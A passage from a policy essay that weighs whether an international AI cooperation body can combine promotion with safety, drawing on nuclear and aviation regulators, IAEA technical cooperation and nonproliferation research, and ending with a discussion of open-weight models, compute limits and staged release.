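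The talks clearly illustrate the realist argument, because the two strongest AI powers discussed the gravest dangers with each other while WAICO's other 37 signatories had no seat. But the talks do not yet show that the two powers will restrain themselves. They have not specified the guardrails they promised, so keeping the promise would not be evidence of restraint. The incident channel could be more useful, because a government that can ask about a suspicious event is less likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

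### The institutionalist reply

In *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, Keohane and Martin (1995) answered Mearsheimer by defending the institutionalist view that organisations can change what self-interested states do. They conceded that no authority above states can enforce agreements and that states cooperate only when they have interests in common. But they asked why governments would commit money and reputation to organisations that make no difference. Mearsheimer's explanation was that American leaders found realism ideologically unattractive, which Keohane and Martin thought implausible. They also noted that he had predicted the decline of NATO and the European Community shortly before both began taking in new members.

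WAICO raises the same difficulty for realists. If organisations merely reflect power, China gains nothing by founding one and the United States has nothing to fear from it. Cronin and Lai's warning makes sense only if WAICO can help create dependence that would not otherwise exist. Realists can answer that China will use WAICO to become more powerful, but they would then be accepting that the organisation has an effect and disputing only who benefits.

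Organisations can change the repeated game in two main ways. They can provide information that helps states discover a breach sooner. Halving the time to detection from two years to one would bring the threshold with *T* = 5 back from 0.71 to 0.5. They can also link issues, so that a state that breaks one promise loses something elsewhere. If a state immediately lost 6 units in trade or technical help after a breach, a gain of 11 would fall to 5, and the threshold would fall from 0.8 to 0.5.

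Keohane and Martin illustrate linkage with the Falklands War of 1982, when members of the European Community imposed sanctions on Argentina in support of Britain. The members linked the sanctions to a separate dispute over contributions to the Community's budget, which gave them something to trade. The United States, which was outside the Community, delayed its support until fighting had begun.

Abbott and Snidal (1998) argue in *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations* that governments need a permanent organisation, and not just a treaty, because it can centralise work that states would otherwise do separately and can act with some independence. For example, a common staff could investigate a faulty medical model once, instead of thirty-eight governments each doing so, and members might trust its findings more than a rival government's.

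Both camps cite the control of oil pollution from tankers as evidence for their view. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, where hardly anyone could catch them. Ships discharged between three and thirty times the legal limit. A new agreement in 1978 required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, which inspectors could see in port, and compliance became almost perfect. Downs and colleagues credit the penalty, since ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Keohane and Martin credit the design of the rule. Both the penalty and the design were necessary, because a port could not have punished a breach that nobody could see, and owners had strong reasons to avoid paying for the tanks.

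The institutionalists' reply is more convincing for access than for frontier safety. Keohane and Martin cite research showing that states worry less about one another's gains when more than two are involved or when everyone stands to gain a lot. Kenya has little to fear if Indonesia gets better X-ray software, so WAICO could help them cooperate by supplying information and a place to negotiate. The race between the United States and China is a much harder case. WAICO has no known right to collect information about either country's frontier models, and the United States is not a member, so it has no membership benefits to lose.

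## Does promoting a technology weaken safety work in the same organisation?

If promotion weakens safety work, a safety regulator should become stricter once it no longer has to promote the technology. The IAEA, ICAO and the ITU have never had this change, but some national bodies have. The United States split its Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, and in 1996 it cut back its aviation regulator's duty to promote flying. Japan moved nuclear safety regulation out of its industry ministry in 2012.

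### The US Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to encourage private nuclear power and to protect the public from its hazards, while the agency continued to make weapons. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* (Walker, 2000) describes how these duties conflicted almost immediately.

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, an advanced type of reactor, on Lake Erie within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety advisers reported that they had too little information to be sure it could run there "without public hazard". The AEC's staff were more optimistic, because the applicants had agreed to do further tests. While the AEC was still reviewing the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress he planned to attend the ground-breaking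 ceremony.

The commissioners granted the permit that August by three votes to one. Harold Vance, who voted for it, admitted that they would not ordinarily grant a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program". The AEC also refused to show Michigan's governor the advisers' report. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, but no one was injured.

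By the late 1960s, reactors had become so large that a melting core might break through the containment building, the last barrier between the fuel and the public. Safety therefore depended on emergency cooling systems, which engineers had hardly tested. The AEC planned to test them in a special reactor in Idaho, but it moved money from that project to breeder reactors despite complaints from its safety staff and advisers. This fits the several-task model, since a working breeder would be a result Congress could see.

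In small preliminary experiments in late 1970 and early 1971, about 90 percent of the emergency cooling water ran out through the same break that had let the original coolant escape. The model core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, so the result proved little about real plants. But the AEC tried to keep the result from the public, and even from the congressional committee that oversaw the agency. At the time, utilities were pressing for faster licences, and the AEC's chairman was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor.

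Walker, the official historian of the agency that replaced the AEC's regulators, concludes that the AEC considered growth more immediate than safety, but not more important. The AEC also imposed safety requirements that the industry opposed. In June 1971 it issued cooling rules that would force some plants to run at lower power.

Congress also pushed for growth. In 1956 two members of the same oversight committee proposed that the AEC build six reactors itself, because they thought private companies were moving too slowly. The AEC would have answered to that committee even without a promotional duty.

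The committee's staff considered separate agencies after the Lake Erie dispute but advised against them, mainly because qualified people would be hard to recruit for purely regulatory work. By 1974 critics of nuclear power wanted to split the AEC because they distrusted it. Nixon also wanted a split after the Arab oil embargo, because a separate agency might license plants faster. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began work on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*).

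### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and the reactor lost coolant. The operators misread the signs and sharply reduced the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was "so preoccupied with the licensing of plants" that it did not put overall safety first. The NRC had this problem even though Congress had removed the promotion of nuclear power from the regulator's duties more than four years earlier.

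The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had received a warning before the accident at Three Mile Island. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio interrupted emergency cooling, as operators later did at Three Mile Island. The NRC published an account of the Davis-Besse incident under the heading "valve malfunction" and left out what the operators had done. One of its inspectors spent about five months trying to get colleagues to act, then went directly to two of the commissioners, who met him one week before the accident.

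The NRC had also considered requiring better instruments for diagnosing accidents as early as 1975, but industry opposition delayed them. It sometimes reduced fines to spare companies financial hardship. The commission thought "some of the old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC. Most of the NRC's staff had come from the AEC, and four years may not have been long enough to change their habits. But an agency that licenses plants one at a time also deals constantly with companies that want licences, whatever its mandate.

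The accident probably changed the NRC more than the split had. The agency stopped granting operating licences for about a year and made plants improve their training, instruments and emergency plans.

### The Federal Aviation Administration

From its creation in 1958, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a duty to promote aviation. In May 1996, a cargo hold fire brought down ValuJet flight 592 in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Critics argued that the FAA could not both protect passengers and promote the industry, as Lunken recounts in *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?*. That October, the *Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996* removed the word "promoting" from the FAA's mandate and gave safety more emphasis.

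The change was smaller than it sounds. Under the section of the U.S. Code still headed *Promotion of civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce*, the FAA's head "shall encourage the development of civil aeronautics" and must act to encourage the expansion of congested airports. The members of Congress who negotiated the final text said they intended only to address a public perception of conflict, not to change the FAA's organisation or functions.

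The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, blamed the ValuJet crash partly on the FAA. After a cargo fire in 1988, the board had recommended smoke detectors in holds of that type, but the FAA declined because it judged that they would cost more than they were worth. In 1998, after the crash, the FAA required both detectors and fire suppression. The board did not list the FAA's dual mandate as a cause, and a regulator with no duty to promote aviation might have reached the same conclusion about the cost.

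The death rate on US airlines then fell steeply. In 1997 the Gore Commission, a White House panel on aviation safety, called for a five-fold cut in accident rates within a decade. The FAA, airlines and manufacturers formed a joint team to pursue this goal, and the team later calculated that the risk of death had fallen by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. This complicates the case for separating promotion from safety work, because the improvement came through closer work with the industry.

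Working more closely with the industry also had drawbacks. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional investigation found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. The crashes happened more than twenty years after Congress took "promoting" out of the law.

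### Japan before and after Fukushima

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between safety and promotion jobs within the ministry, so an inspector might later work in the office responsible for promoting more reactors.

In 2012 an independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima accident "profoundly manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. The nuclear regulator, NISA, and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its power, but NISA did not make TEPCO fix this. NISA also failed to pass on precautions that the United States had adopted after the attacks of September 2001. The commission thought these precautions might have prevented the accident.

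No other country offers stronger official evidence than Japan that promoting nuclear power did harm. But Japan had already tried a form of separation in 1978, when it moved safety out of its atomic energy commission and gave it to a new Nuclear Safety Commission with no promotional duty. In the early 1990s the new commission considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of power, and it asked the power companies to draft the reasons why this was unnecessary. The commission had a small staff and could only advise, so despite its independence, it had little ability to challenge the companies.

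The companies' own choices also mattered. The Onagawa plant, run by a different company, was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and was hit by a tsunami of about 13 metres. It shut down safely, largely because its builders had put it almost 15 metres above the sea, while the reactor buildings at Fukushima Daiichi stood at about 10 metres.

In September 2012 Japan created the Nuclear Regulation Authority and restricted the return of its staff to ministries that promote nuclear power. The authority has been much stricter. It barred TEPCO from running its largest plant from 2021 to 2023 because of security failures. In 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because an active fault might lie beneath it, the first such refusal under its rules.

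These decisions were expensive for the companies, so they are good evidence of changed conduct. But the authority began work after a disaster, when most of the public distrusted nuclear power and nearly every reactor was already shut. A reformed NISA might have become stricter too. The parliamentary commission warned that replacing people and renaming institutions would not be enough.

### A comparison of 144 US agencies

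Governments usually reorganise regulators after a failure, so it is hard to separate the effect of the new structure from that of the failure. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan 2012), a dissertation that became a book in 2017, compared agencies that had different structures during the same period. Between 2002 and 2008 the White House budget office rated nearly every federal programme, partly on whether the programme had met its goals. Carrigan combined the ratings for 1,062 programmes into scores for 144 agencies, and classed an agency as having several purposes if it ran at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another kind.

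| Type of agency | Number | Average score out of 100 | Staff who strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 | 31.9% |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 | 32.3% |
| Both | 38 | 47.9 | 29.1% |

The agencies that did both scored 9 points lower than all the others taken together. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 2 percent of the time. After Carrigan adjusted for funding and for the agencies' political leanings or parent departments, the gap was about 9.5 points, or a fifth of the average score for agencies with several purposes.

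If promotion crowded out safety, an agency would be expected to neglect regulation and do well at its other work. Carrigan found no sign of this. The mixed agencies' regulatory programmes scored 49.0 and their other programmes 48.2, so both suffered about equally. Staff uncertainty about goals explained only part of the gap in scores between the mixed agencies and the rest.

The scores record whether an agency met its goals, not how many accidents it prevented, and President George W. Bush's budget office gave higher scores to agencies with more conservative reputations. The "other" work could be anything from collecting taxes to giving grants, so the study is about mixed mandates in general rather than promotion in particular.

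Carrigan's main case study is a reason not to split up agencies with conflicting roles automatically. The Minerals Management Service (MMS) regulated offshore drilling in the United States, leased out the seabed and collected the government's share of the revenue. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion and oil spill in 2010, the government broke up the agency because of its "conflicting missions". Carrigan found that the revenue staff already worked quite separately from the staff who oversaw drilling, so the split partly addressed a conflict that the agency had managed internally. The leasing and safety staff, however, worked closely together and needed each other's information.

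From the mid-1990s, Congress and successive presidents had also pushed for deep-water exploration, and outside advisers had encouraged the MMS to cooperate with companies. Deep-water drilling brought in billions of dollars but made the inspectors' job harder. The MMS was itself the product of a reorganisation. According to a Cato Institute review of the 2017 book, the government created it in 1982 because the previous agency had failed to balance collecting royalties with its scientific work.

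Carrigan also modelled when politicians should give two tasks to one agency. The answer depends on whether outside events affect both tasks in the same way. If they do, combining the tasks neither helps nor harms much. If a change such as the move into deep water makes one task easier and the other harder, a single agency can shift people and money to where they are needed, but its staff are more likely to misjudge which task politicians care about most.

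### The IAEA and nuclear accidents

The IAEA's safety standards are advisory for any reactor that the agency did not help to build. This could be because the agency has a duty to promote nuclear energy, or because governments insist on controlling what happens on their own territory. We would expect the agency's staff to resist stronger rules in the first case, and member states to resist them in the second.

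When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. The IAEA had published guidelines on reporting such accidents the year before, but no government had to follow them. Within five months, governments turned the advice into two treaties, one on notifying other countries of an accident and one on helping after it. The IAEA had the same promotional mandate before and after Chernobyl, and only governments' willingness to bind themselves had changed. This suggests that the earlier rules were weak because governments guarded their sovereignty, rather than because the IAEA promoted nuclear energy.

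Neither treaty sets rules for running a reactor safely. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety does, but in general terms. Its preamble leaves responsibility for safety with the state where the plant is. Governments report on their plants every three years and question one another about the reports. The convention provides for no inspectors or penalties, but it requires each country to separate its regulator effectively from any body that promotes nuclear energy. So the governments that run the IAEA, which both promotes nuclear energy and works on safety, rejected that combination for their own regulators.

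Japan joined this convention at the start and kept NISA inside the industry ministry. In 2007 Japan invited an IAEA mission to review its regulation. The reviewers were mostly regulators from other countries. They judged NISA effectively independent of the ministry's energy agency and suggested only that Japanese law make this clearer, but five years later Japan's parliamentary commission found collusion.

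The 2007 mission is the step that promotion most plausibly explains, since an organisation that promotes nuclear power has little reason to embarrass one of the technology's largest users. But the mission also depended on Japan's invitation and cooperation, and visiting regulators may be gentle with a colleague who could soon be reviewing them. A safety-only body working on the same terms would have faced both problems.

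After Fukushima, the head of the IAEA, which promotes nuclear energy, asked for the authority to make stricter safety checks, but its member states refused. In June 2011 Director General Yukiya Amano proposed that international experts review one in ten of the world's reactors, chosen at random, over three years. Several governments with large nuclear programmes objected, and the action plan that the members adopted in September kept reviews voluntary.

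Switzerland then proposed a binding amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. It would have required new plants to be designed to prevent accidents that contaminate land for years, and older plants to move towards the same goal where possible. The United States and Russia were among the countries that opposed it. American officials argued that ratification would take years and leave countries under different rules, while critics suspected that the officials wanted to avoid the cost of upgrading old reactors. In February 2015 the parties settled for the Vienna Declaration, which states similar principles but is not binding.

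If the critics were right, governments weakened the rules by promoting their own industries. Dividing the IAEA would not have changed how those governments voted.

Euratom, the European Union's nuclear arm, has existed since 1957 and also has a mandate to help nuclear industries grow. In 2014 it nevertheless adopted a binding safety goal much like the Swiss one, and the EU's court can fine governments that do not carry out Euratom rules. Euratom's members had already accepted common laws and a common court. A promotional organisation can therefore have strict safety rules if its members are willing to give up some control. The IAEA's safeguards against weapons, which are compulsory for most countries, support the same conclusion.

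The IAEA may still be biased despite this evidence. Under a 1959 agreement, it and the World Health Organization each consult the other before starting work in which the other has a substantial interest. Critics say the agreement has discouraged independent research on radiation and health, but the WHO denies this. The IAEA's role in promoting nuclear technology may well affect what it studies and how bluntly its reviewers write, but it is a much poorer explanation for the lack of binding rules.

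### Why safety serves growth in aviation

ICAO also promotes an industry, and its members guard their sovereignty just as closely. Yet MIT researchers estimate that the risk of death from flying fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. International standards explain only part of this improvement, but promoting air travel clearly did not prevent it.

Passengers' fear of crashes gives airlines a reason to want safety. ValuJet stopped flying for more than three months after its 1996 crash, and the following year it merged with a smaller airline and took that airline's name, AirTran. A crash can also frighten people away from other airlines, so an airline has some interest in its competitors' safety, and a government that wants tourists has an interest in ICAO's standards. Governments can also refuse aircraft from countries with lax rules, whereas a country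 doesn't need its neighbours' permission to keep a badly run reactor operating.

Nuclear companies fear accidents too, and the AEC's officials understood in the 1950s that one disaster could destroy their industry. But airlines operate tens of thousands of flights a day, and many small failures reveal a weakness before it kills anyone. A reactor can run for decades with an inadequate sea wall without any such warning. The people most at risk from a reactor are its neighbours, who may not buy its electricity.

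Fear protects passengers only when they know about the danger. In July 2014 a missile shot down Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. Ukraine had closed the airspace only up to 32,000 feet, and 160 flights crossed the area that day. Dutch investigators found that Ukraine had enough reason to close the airspace completely. ICAO's rules left that decision to Ukraine, and most airlines assumed that an open route was safe.

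ICAO has also done much less for people who are not on board. In 1997 the Kyoto Protocol asked developed countries to work through ICAO to limit aviation's greenhouse gas emissions. ICAO's members took until 2016 to agree on a scheme, which covers only emissions above a baseline and is voluntary until 2027. Emissions are not a safety matter in ICAO's sense, but its handling of them shows how it behaves when a harm does not put passengers off flying.

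### When the two tasks conflict

Promotion and safety conflict most when the people who may be hurt are not the customers, and when accidents are so rare that an organisation can be careless for decades without having one. Deadlines make the conflict worse. The AEC approved the Lake Erie reactor early because the drawbacks of delay were immediate, while the danger was uncertain and years away. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* found that the conflict is also worse when an agency has to both help and restrain the same companies.

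An organisation's internal rules can limit the harm that promotion does to safety work. After the Lake Erie dispute, Congress made the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) publish its advisers' reports on reactor applications and hold public hearings. The commissioners could still overrule the advisers, but no longer in secret. The AEC kept its dual mandate to promote and regulate nuclear power, and the change cost far less than a new agency. But the rules covered only reactor applications, and in 1971 the AEC hid test results that were not part of any application.

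Better evidence would come from regulators that governments split without being forced to by a disaster. Norway did this in 2004, when it moved responsibility for safety from its Petroleum Directorate to a new authority. Researchers could compare how often the two bodies stopped drilling or ordered repairs, adjusting for the number and age of the platforms. Carrigan suggests studying the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms, whose law enforcement and tax work Congress separated in 2002. If regulators became stricter after such splits while similar undivided ones did not, the case for separation would be much stronger.

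The best test for international bodies would be for a promotional organisation and a safety-only one to review the same plants independently. If the promotional organisation regularly missed or softened faults that the other reported, sovereignty could not explain the difference, because both would need the same government's permission to enter. WAICO could produce simpler evidence from its first project by publishing every objection its safety staff raised and whether the project went ahead anyway.

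## Does sharing a technology buy restraint or spread the danger?

Promoting a technology can do harm even when nobody neglects safety, because the help itself may be useful to someone who wants a weapon. A physicist who learns to run a research reactor also learns things that a bomb programme needs. But a country that depends on foreign fuel and advice risks losing both if it builds a bomb. Political scientists have tested both ideas against decades of nuclear assistance and still disagree about which effect is larger.

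### How the IAEA's technical cooperation works

A technical cooperation project begins with a government's request. IAEA staff assess the request, and the Board of Governors approves the programme, normally for two years at a time. The agency then supplies equipment, training, fellowships and other services, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Typical projects help hospitals treat cancer with radiation or help farmers breed hardier crops.

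The Statute requires a promise of peaceful use, and rules the Board adopted in 1979 also require safeguards on projects involving the most sensitive technologies. These include uranium enrichment and reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, because either can produce the material for a bomb. The Board can also withhold help. In November 2006 it set aside Iran's request for help with a reactor at Arak that would have been well suited to making plutonium. In March 2007, after the UN Security Council had imposed sanctions, the Board suspended or restricted 22 Iranian projects.

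The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, which the United States then classed as sponsors of terrorism, received more than $55 million in technical cooperation from the International Atomic Energy Agency from 1997 to 2007. India, Israel and Pakistan, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, also received help. GAO wanted stronger oversight of the programme. The $55 million works out at about $1.25 million per country per year, which is far too little to buy a power reactor but can pay for training, and a bomb programme needs trained people.

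The agency had a reason not to follow the American list, because its Statute limits the political conditions it may attach to its help. In follow-up testimony in 2011, GAO acknowledged that the vast majority of projects had not transferred sensitive materials or technology.

### Does nuclear help lead to weapons?

The best-known evidence that sharing a technology spreads the danger comes from *Spreading Temptation*, for which Fuhrmann (2009) collected more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of governments signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a nuclear weapons programme and to acquire a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Fuhrmann concluded that even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the risk, and that no assistance is "proliferation-proof".

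Four scholars responded in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). One of them, Matthew Kroenig, had just published a book that identified a narrower danger. *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (Hymans, 2011) summarises Kroenig as blaming "sensitive" help, such as exports of reprocessing technology. If Kroenig is right, an organisation can share most of a technology safely by withholding a short list of items, whereas Fuhrmann's view implies that no such list would be enough.

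Those studies examined help from governments. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the IAEA's own programme, which earlier research had ignored although it was the most widely available source of assistance. They linked the agency's help with the fuel cycle, meaning preparing reactor fuel and dealing with it after use, to a higher risk of weapons programmes. This fits Kroenig's view better than Fuhrmann's, because fuel-cycle work is the kind of assistance closest to bomb-making. The finding is not a reason to end medical assistance, such as support for cancer clinics.

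None of these associations proves that help causes weapons programmes, since governments that already want a bomb have more reason to ask for help. Suppose that 20 of 100 countries are interested in nuclear weapons, and that half of those 20 will start a weapons programme whether or not they get help, while none of the other 80 will. Sixteen of the 20 get civilian nuclear help, as do 20 of the other 80. Of the 36 recipients, 8 start a weapons programme (22 percent), compared with 2 of the 64 countries without help (3 percent). Recipients are about seven times as likely to start a programme, even though help has no effect in this example.

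Researchers can adjust for wealth, wars and rivalries, but not for ambitions that governments keep secret. Sweden designed its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for weapons, according to *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017). Sweden's interest in the bomb helped lead to its reactors, so a study that missed this could wrongly treat the reactors as the cause of the interest. The opposite bias can arise if suppliers turn down countries they distrust, which would make sharing look safer than it is.

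Miller looked only at power reactors. Twenty-eight countries began building or inherited them and did not pursue nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2009. Of the seventeen countries that pursued weapons between 1954 and 2009, only five had started an energy programme first, and only Argentina already had a power reactor running. The table covers 1954 to 2000 and counts each country once per year.

| Power reactors | Country-years | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme |
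|---|---|---|
| None operating | 5,606 | 0.25% |
| At least one operating | 592 | 0.17% |
| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% |
| At least one operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% |

The alarming figure in the last row, 0.51 percent of 780, represents only about four weapons programmes. One of them was Iran's, which began while work on the country's reactor had stopped. When Miller adjusted for wealth and industrial capacity, countries with a reactor in operation or under construction had 40 percent higher odds of starting a weapons programme, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. So few countries have ever sought a bomb that Miller's figures can't rule out a modest effect of reactors, though they make a large one unlikely.

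Even fewer countries went on to get a bomb. Since 1954, four of the nine countries that sought weapons alongside an energy programme succeeded, as did three of the eight that had no energy programme. North Korea is hard to classify. Counting it as having an energy programme raises the success rate for countries with one from 44 to 50 percent and lowers the rate for those without from 38 to 29 percent.

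Fuhrmann and Miller contradict each other less directly than their papers' titles suggest. Fuhrmann counted many kinds of agreement, and more than 20 countries in the data signed a nuclear power agreement but never started building a power reactor. Miller left out research reactors, which are smaller and generate no electricity but can still make plutonium.

### How help might restrain a government

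Miller argues that a nuclear power programme might hold a country back from building a bomb, because foreign intelligence agencies and inspectors watch the country more closely and sanctions can cut off the programme's fuel.

The evidence on intelligence comes from 60 declassified American assessments of 15 countries that were seeking nuclear weapons. Analysts underestimated progress in 52 percent of the assessments of countries without power reactors, but in only 15 percent of those of countries with a reactor operating or under construction. They overestimated progress in 15 percent of assessments in the first group and 48 percent in the second. A reactor therefore made American analysts more suspicious but not much more accurate. That suspicion may still deter a government from pursuing weapons, but false alarms can lead to punishment of a government that has done less than its critics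 believe.

Dependence on foreign fuel can give the supplier leverage, as it did in Taiwan. When the United States put pressure on Taiwan's nuclear programme in 1977, most of the Taiwanese officials at a meeting on how to respond said they had to give in, because nuclear plants would soon supply half of the island's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced a similar threat. Both gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s, but they also relied on the United States for their defence, as Miller acknowledges, so fuel was only part of the pressure.

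A determined government can avoid this pressure by staying out of the bargain. Israel built its reactor in secret and had no public power programme to lose. Iraq secretly acquired enrichment technology in the 1980s, while American analysts were still looking for a power reactor. Civilian help therefore seems most likely to restrain governments that want electricity more than a bomb.

Hymans suggests that nuclear help can also hold back a weapons programme through its effect on scientists' careers. Yugoslavia received generous nuclear help from the United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe in the 1950s and 1960s, with few controls. Contacts abroad gave its scientists other places to work and more confidence to object at home. Some left and others argued with the regime, and the programme eventually collapsed. Hymans also cites statistical work by Philipp Bleek, who found in some models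 that countries that received civilian help were less likely to acquire a bomb. Bleek doubted that the help was the reason and suspected a missing variable, so the selection problem can make help look either more or less dangerous than it is.

### India's test in 1974

India exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974. "We basically gave it to them," the arms control expert Joseph Cirincione later said of the Indian bomb.

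The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor near Bombay that Canada had agreed in 1956 to supply. The United States provided heavy water, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium, and trained many Indian nuclear scientists. India built the plant that extracted the plutonium and designed the explosive itself. The reactor and the heavy water were supplied bilaterally, not by the IAEA, which did not yet exist when Canada made its offer.

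CIRUS was not under IAEA safeguards. India had promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes, and its government insisted that it had kept this promise because the test was a "peaceful nuclear explosion". This claim was less strange in 1974 than it would be now, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both tried using nuclear explosions for excavation, and Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty provided for sharing the benefits of such explosions with countries that renounced nuclear weapons.

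This case supports Fuhrmann's warning about help that looks innocent. India did have a power programme, but the reactor in this case, CIRUS, was of a type that Miller left out. The case is weaker evidence against sharing a technology through an international organisation, because if the IAEA had supplied CIRUS, its Statute would have required safeguards and allowed inspectors in.

India might well have built a bomb without foreign help. China had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear weapon two years later, and India had capable scientists. But the help probably brought India's test forward. Dhruva, the larger reactor that India designed itself, did not start up until 1985.

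Canada ended its nuclear cooperation after the test, but it could not take back the CIRUS reactor, which ran until 2010. Suppliers tightened the rules for later customers instead. From 1978 the United States exported nuclear technology only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, and in 1992 the main supplier countries agreed on the same condition.

### What an AI organisation could share

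The CIRUS reactor could make plutonium as well as do research, and Canada had no way to recall it. Before sharing a technology, an AI organisation could ask whether the technology also has a dangerous use and whether it could be recalled.

| Type of help | Can the supplier limit it to safe uses? | Can the supplier take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Partly, by choosing the subjects | No |
| Applications | Mostly, if the product does one job | Yes, if it runs on the supplier's servers |
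| Computing power | Large training runs, yes; everyday use, hardly | Yes for online access; no for delivered chips |
| Open-weight models | No | No |

China plans to offer its 5,000 AI training places through cooperation centres in groups such as the African Union and BRICS, according to Chatham House. The danger depends largely on the subject taught. A course on testing medical software teaches a criminal very little, but a course on finding flaws in software is as useful for breaking into a network as for repairing one, and that knowledge cannot be withdrawn later. Much of what an AI course teaches is already online, so it probably adds less to the danger than reactor training did in the 1950s, though practical experience with large models is harder to get. The Yugoslav case also suggests that training can work against fairness, because a Kenyan engineer who trains in Shanghai may take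 a job there and never work in a Kenyan ministry.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five international security arrangements and suggests that an AI agreement could attract members by sharing safe and responsible applications. It cites the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which helps its members with peaceful chemistry. A program that reads chest X-rays can't be used to write malware, though it can miss a tumour. A medical chatbot built on a general-purpose model may be less safe than it looks, because a user might get the model to do something else. Governments can also abuse some narrow tools. For example, speech recognition that transcribes a doctor's notes can transcribe a tapped phone call.

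An organisation can limit what members do with its computers by limiting how many chips each member gets. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a training run at the limit in Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, 2.5 × 10²⁵ calculations, would take about 72 days on 10,000 chips and nearly 20 years on 100. A university with 100 chips could therefore do a good deal of research without coming near the frontier.

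A cap on chips does much less to prevent misuse, because running a finished model takes far less computation than training one. The same 100 chips could run a downloaded model for a hospital or for a gang of fraudsters, and the two uses may look alike from outside. The organisation could ask users to identify themselves and examine their records after a complaint. Many governments would refuse closer monitoring, because it would let the organisation read confidential work such as patients' files.

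### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are the hardest case because developers give up control of them on release. They are also very capable. Chatham House reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released just before the Shanghai conference in July 2026, ranked third on one performance index by August. The index cannot cover unreleased models, so the true frontier may be further ahead.

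Sharing AI can secure little restraint when open models are this good. Taiwan gave in partly because it had no easy substitute for American fuel. A government that lost access to the best closed model could switch to an open one that is nearly as good, but it would still need computers to run it. Even at half a byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes. Holding them requires 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and running the model requires more memory. Computing power may therefore give a supplier more influence than models do, though smaller models need much less of it and online services rent out access to the large ones.

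Open release also makes misuse harder to stop. If a criminal uses a closed model through a stolen account, the developer can close the account once it finds it, but it can't disable an open model that the criminal has downloaded to their own computer.

But some of the harm would continue even if companies stopped releasing weights, because criminals could steal more accounts and the models already on the internet would stay there.

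The case for open models is strong, particularly for the countries that WAICO is meant to serve. A hospital can run one on its own machines without sending patients' records abroad. Local engineers can adapt a model to a language that no foreign company thinks worth supporting. No supplier can switch it off during a political quarrel, which matters after the disruption American export controls caused in the summer of 2026. Security teams can also use open models to look for flaws in, say, a power company's software without showing the code to a foreign firm. If only a few companies and governments controlled the best AI, they would gain a great deal of power over everyone else.

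An organisation that helps a ministry use a model already on the internet adds little to the danger, because criminals can download it anyway. It adds more if it pays developers to release models they would otherwise have kept closed, or if it endorses a model that nobody has tested. WAICO's task of encouraging open source could cover any of these.

WAICO could reduce the risk by supporting new models in stages. Members would first use a model on the developer's servers while outside experts tested it and software companies repaired the flaws it found. If the tests went well, the developer would release the weights some months later. Even a six-month delay would help in cybersecurity, where defenders can fix a flaw once they know about it. A delay would help far less if the model could help someone make a pathogen, because a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software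 patch. It would be better not to release the weights of such a model at all.

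## Can an intergovernmental body find breaches and get them corrected?

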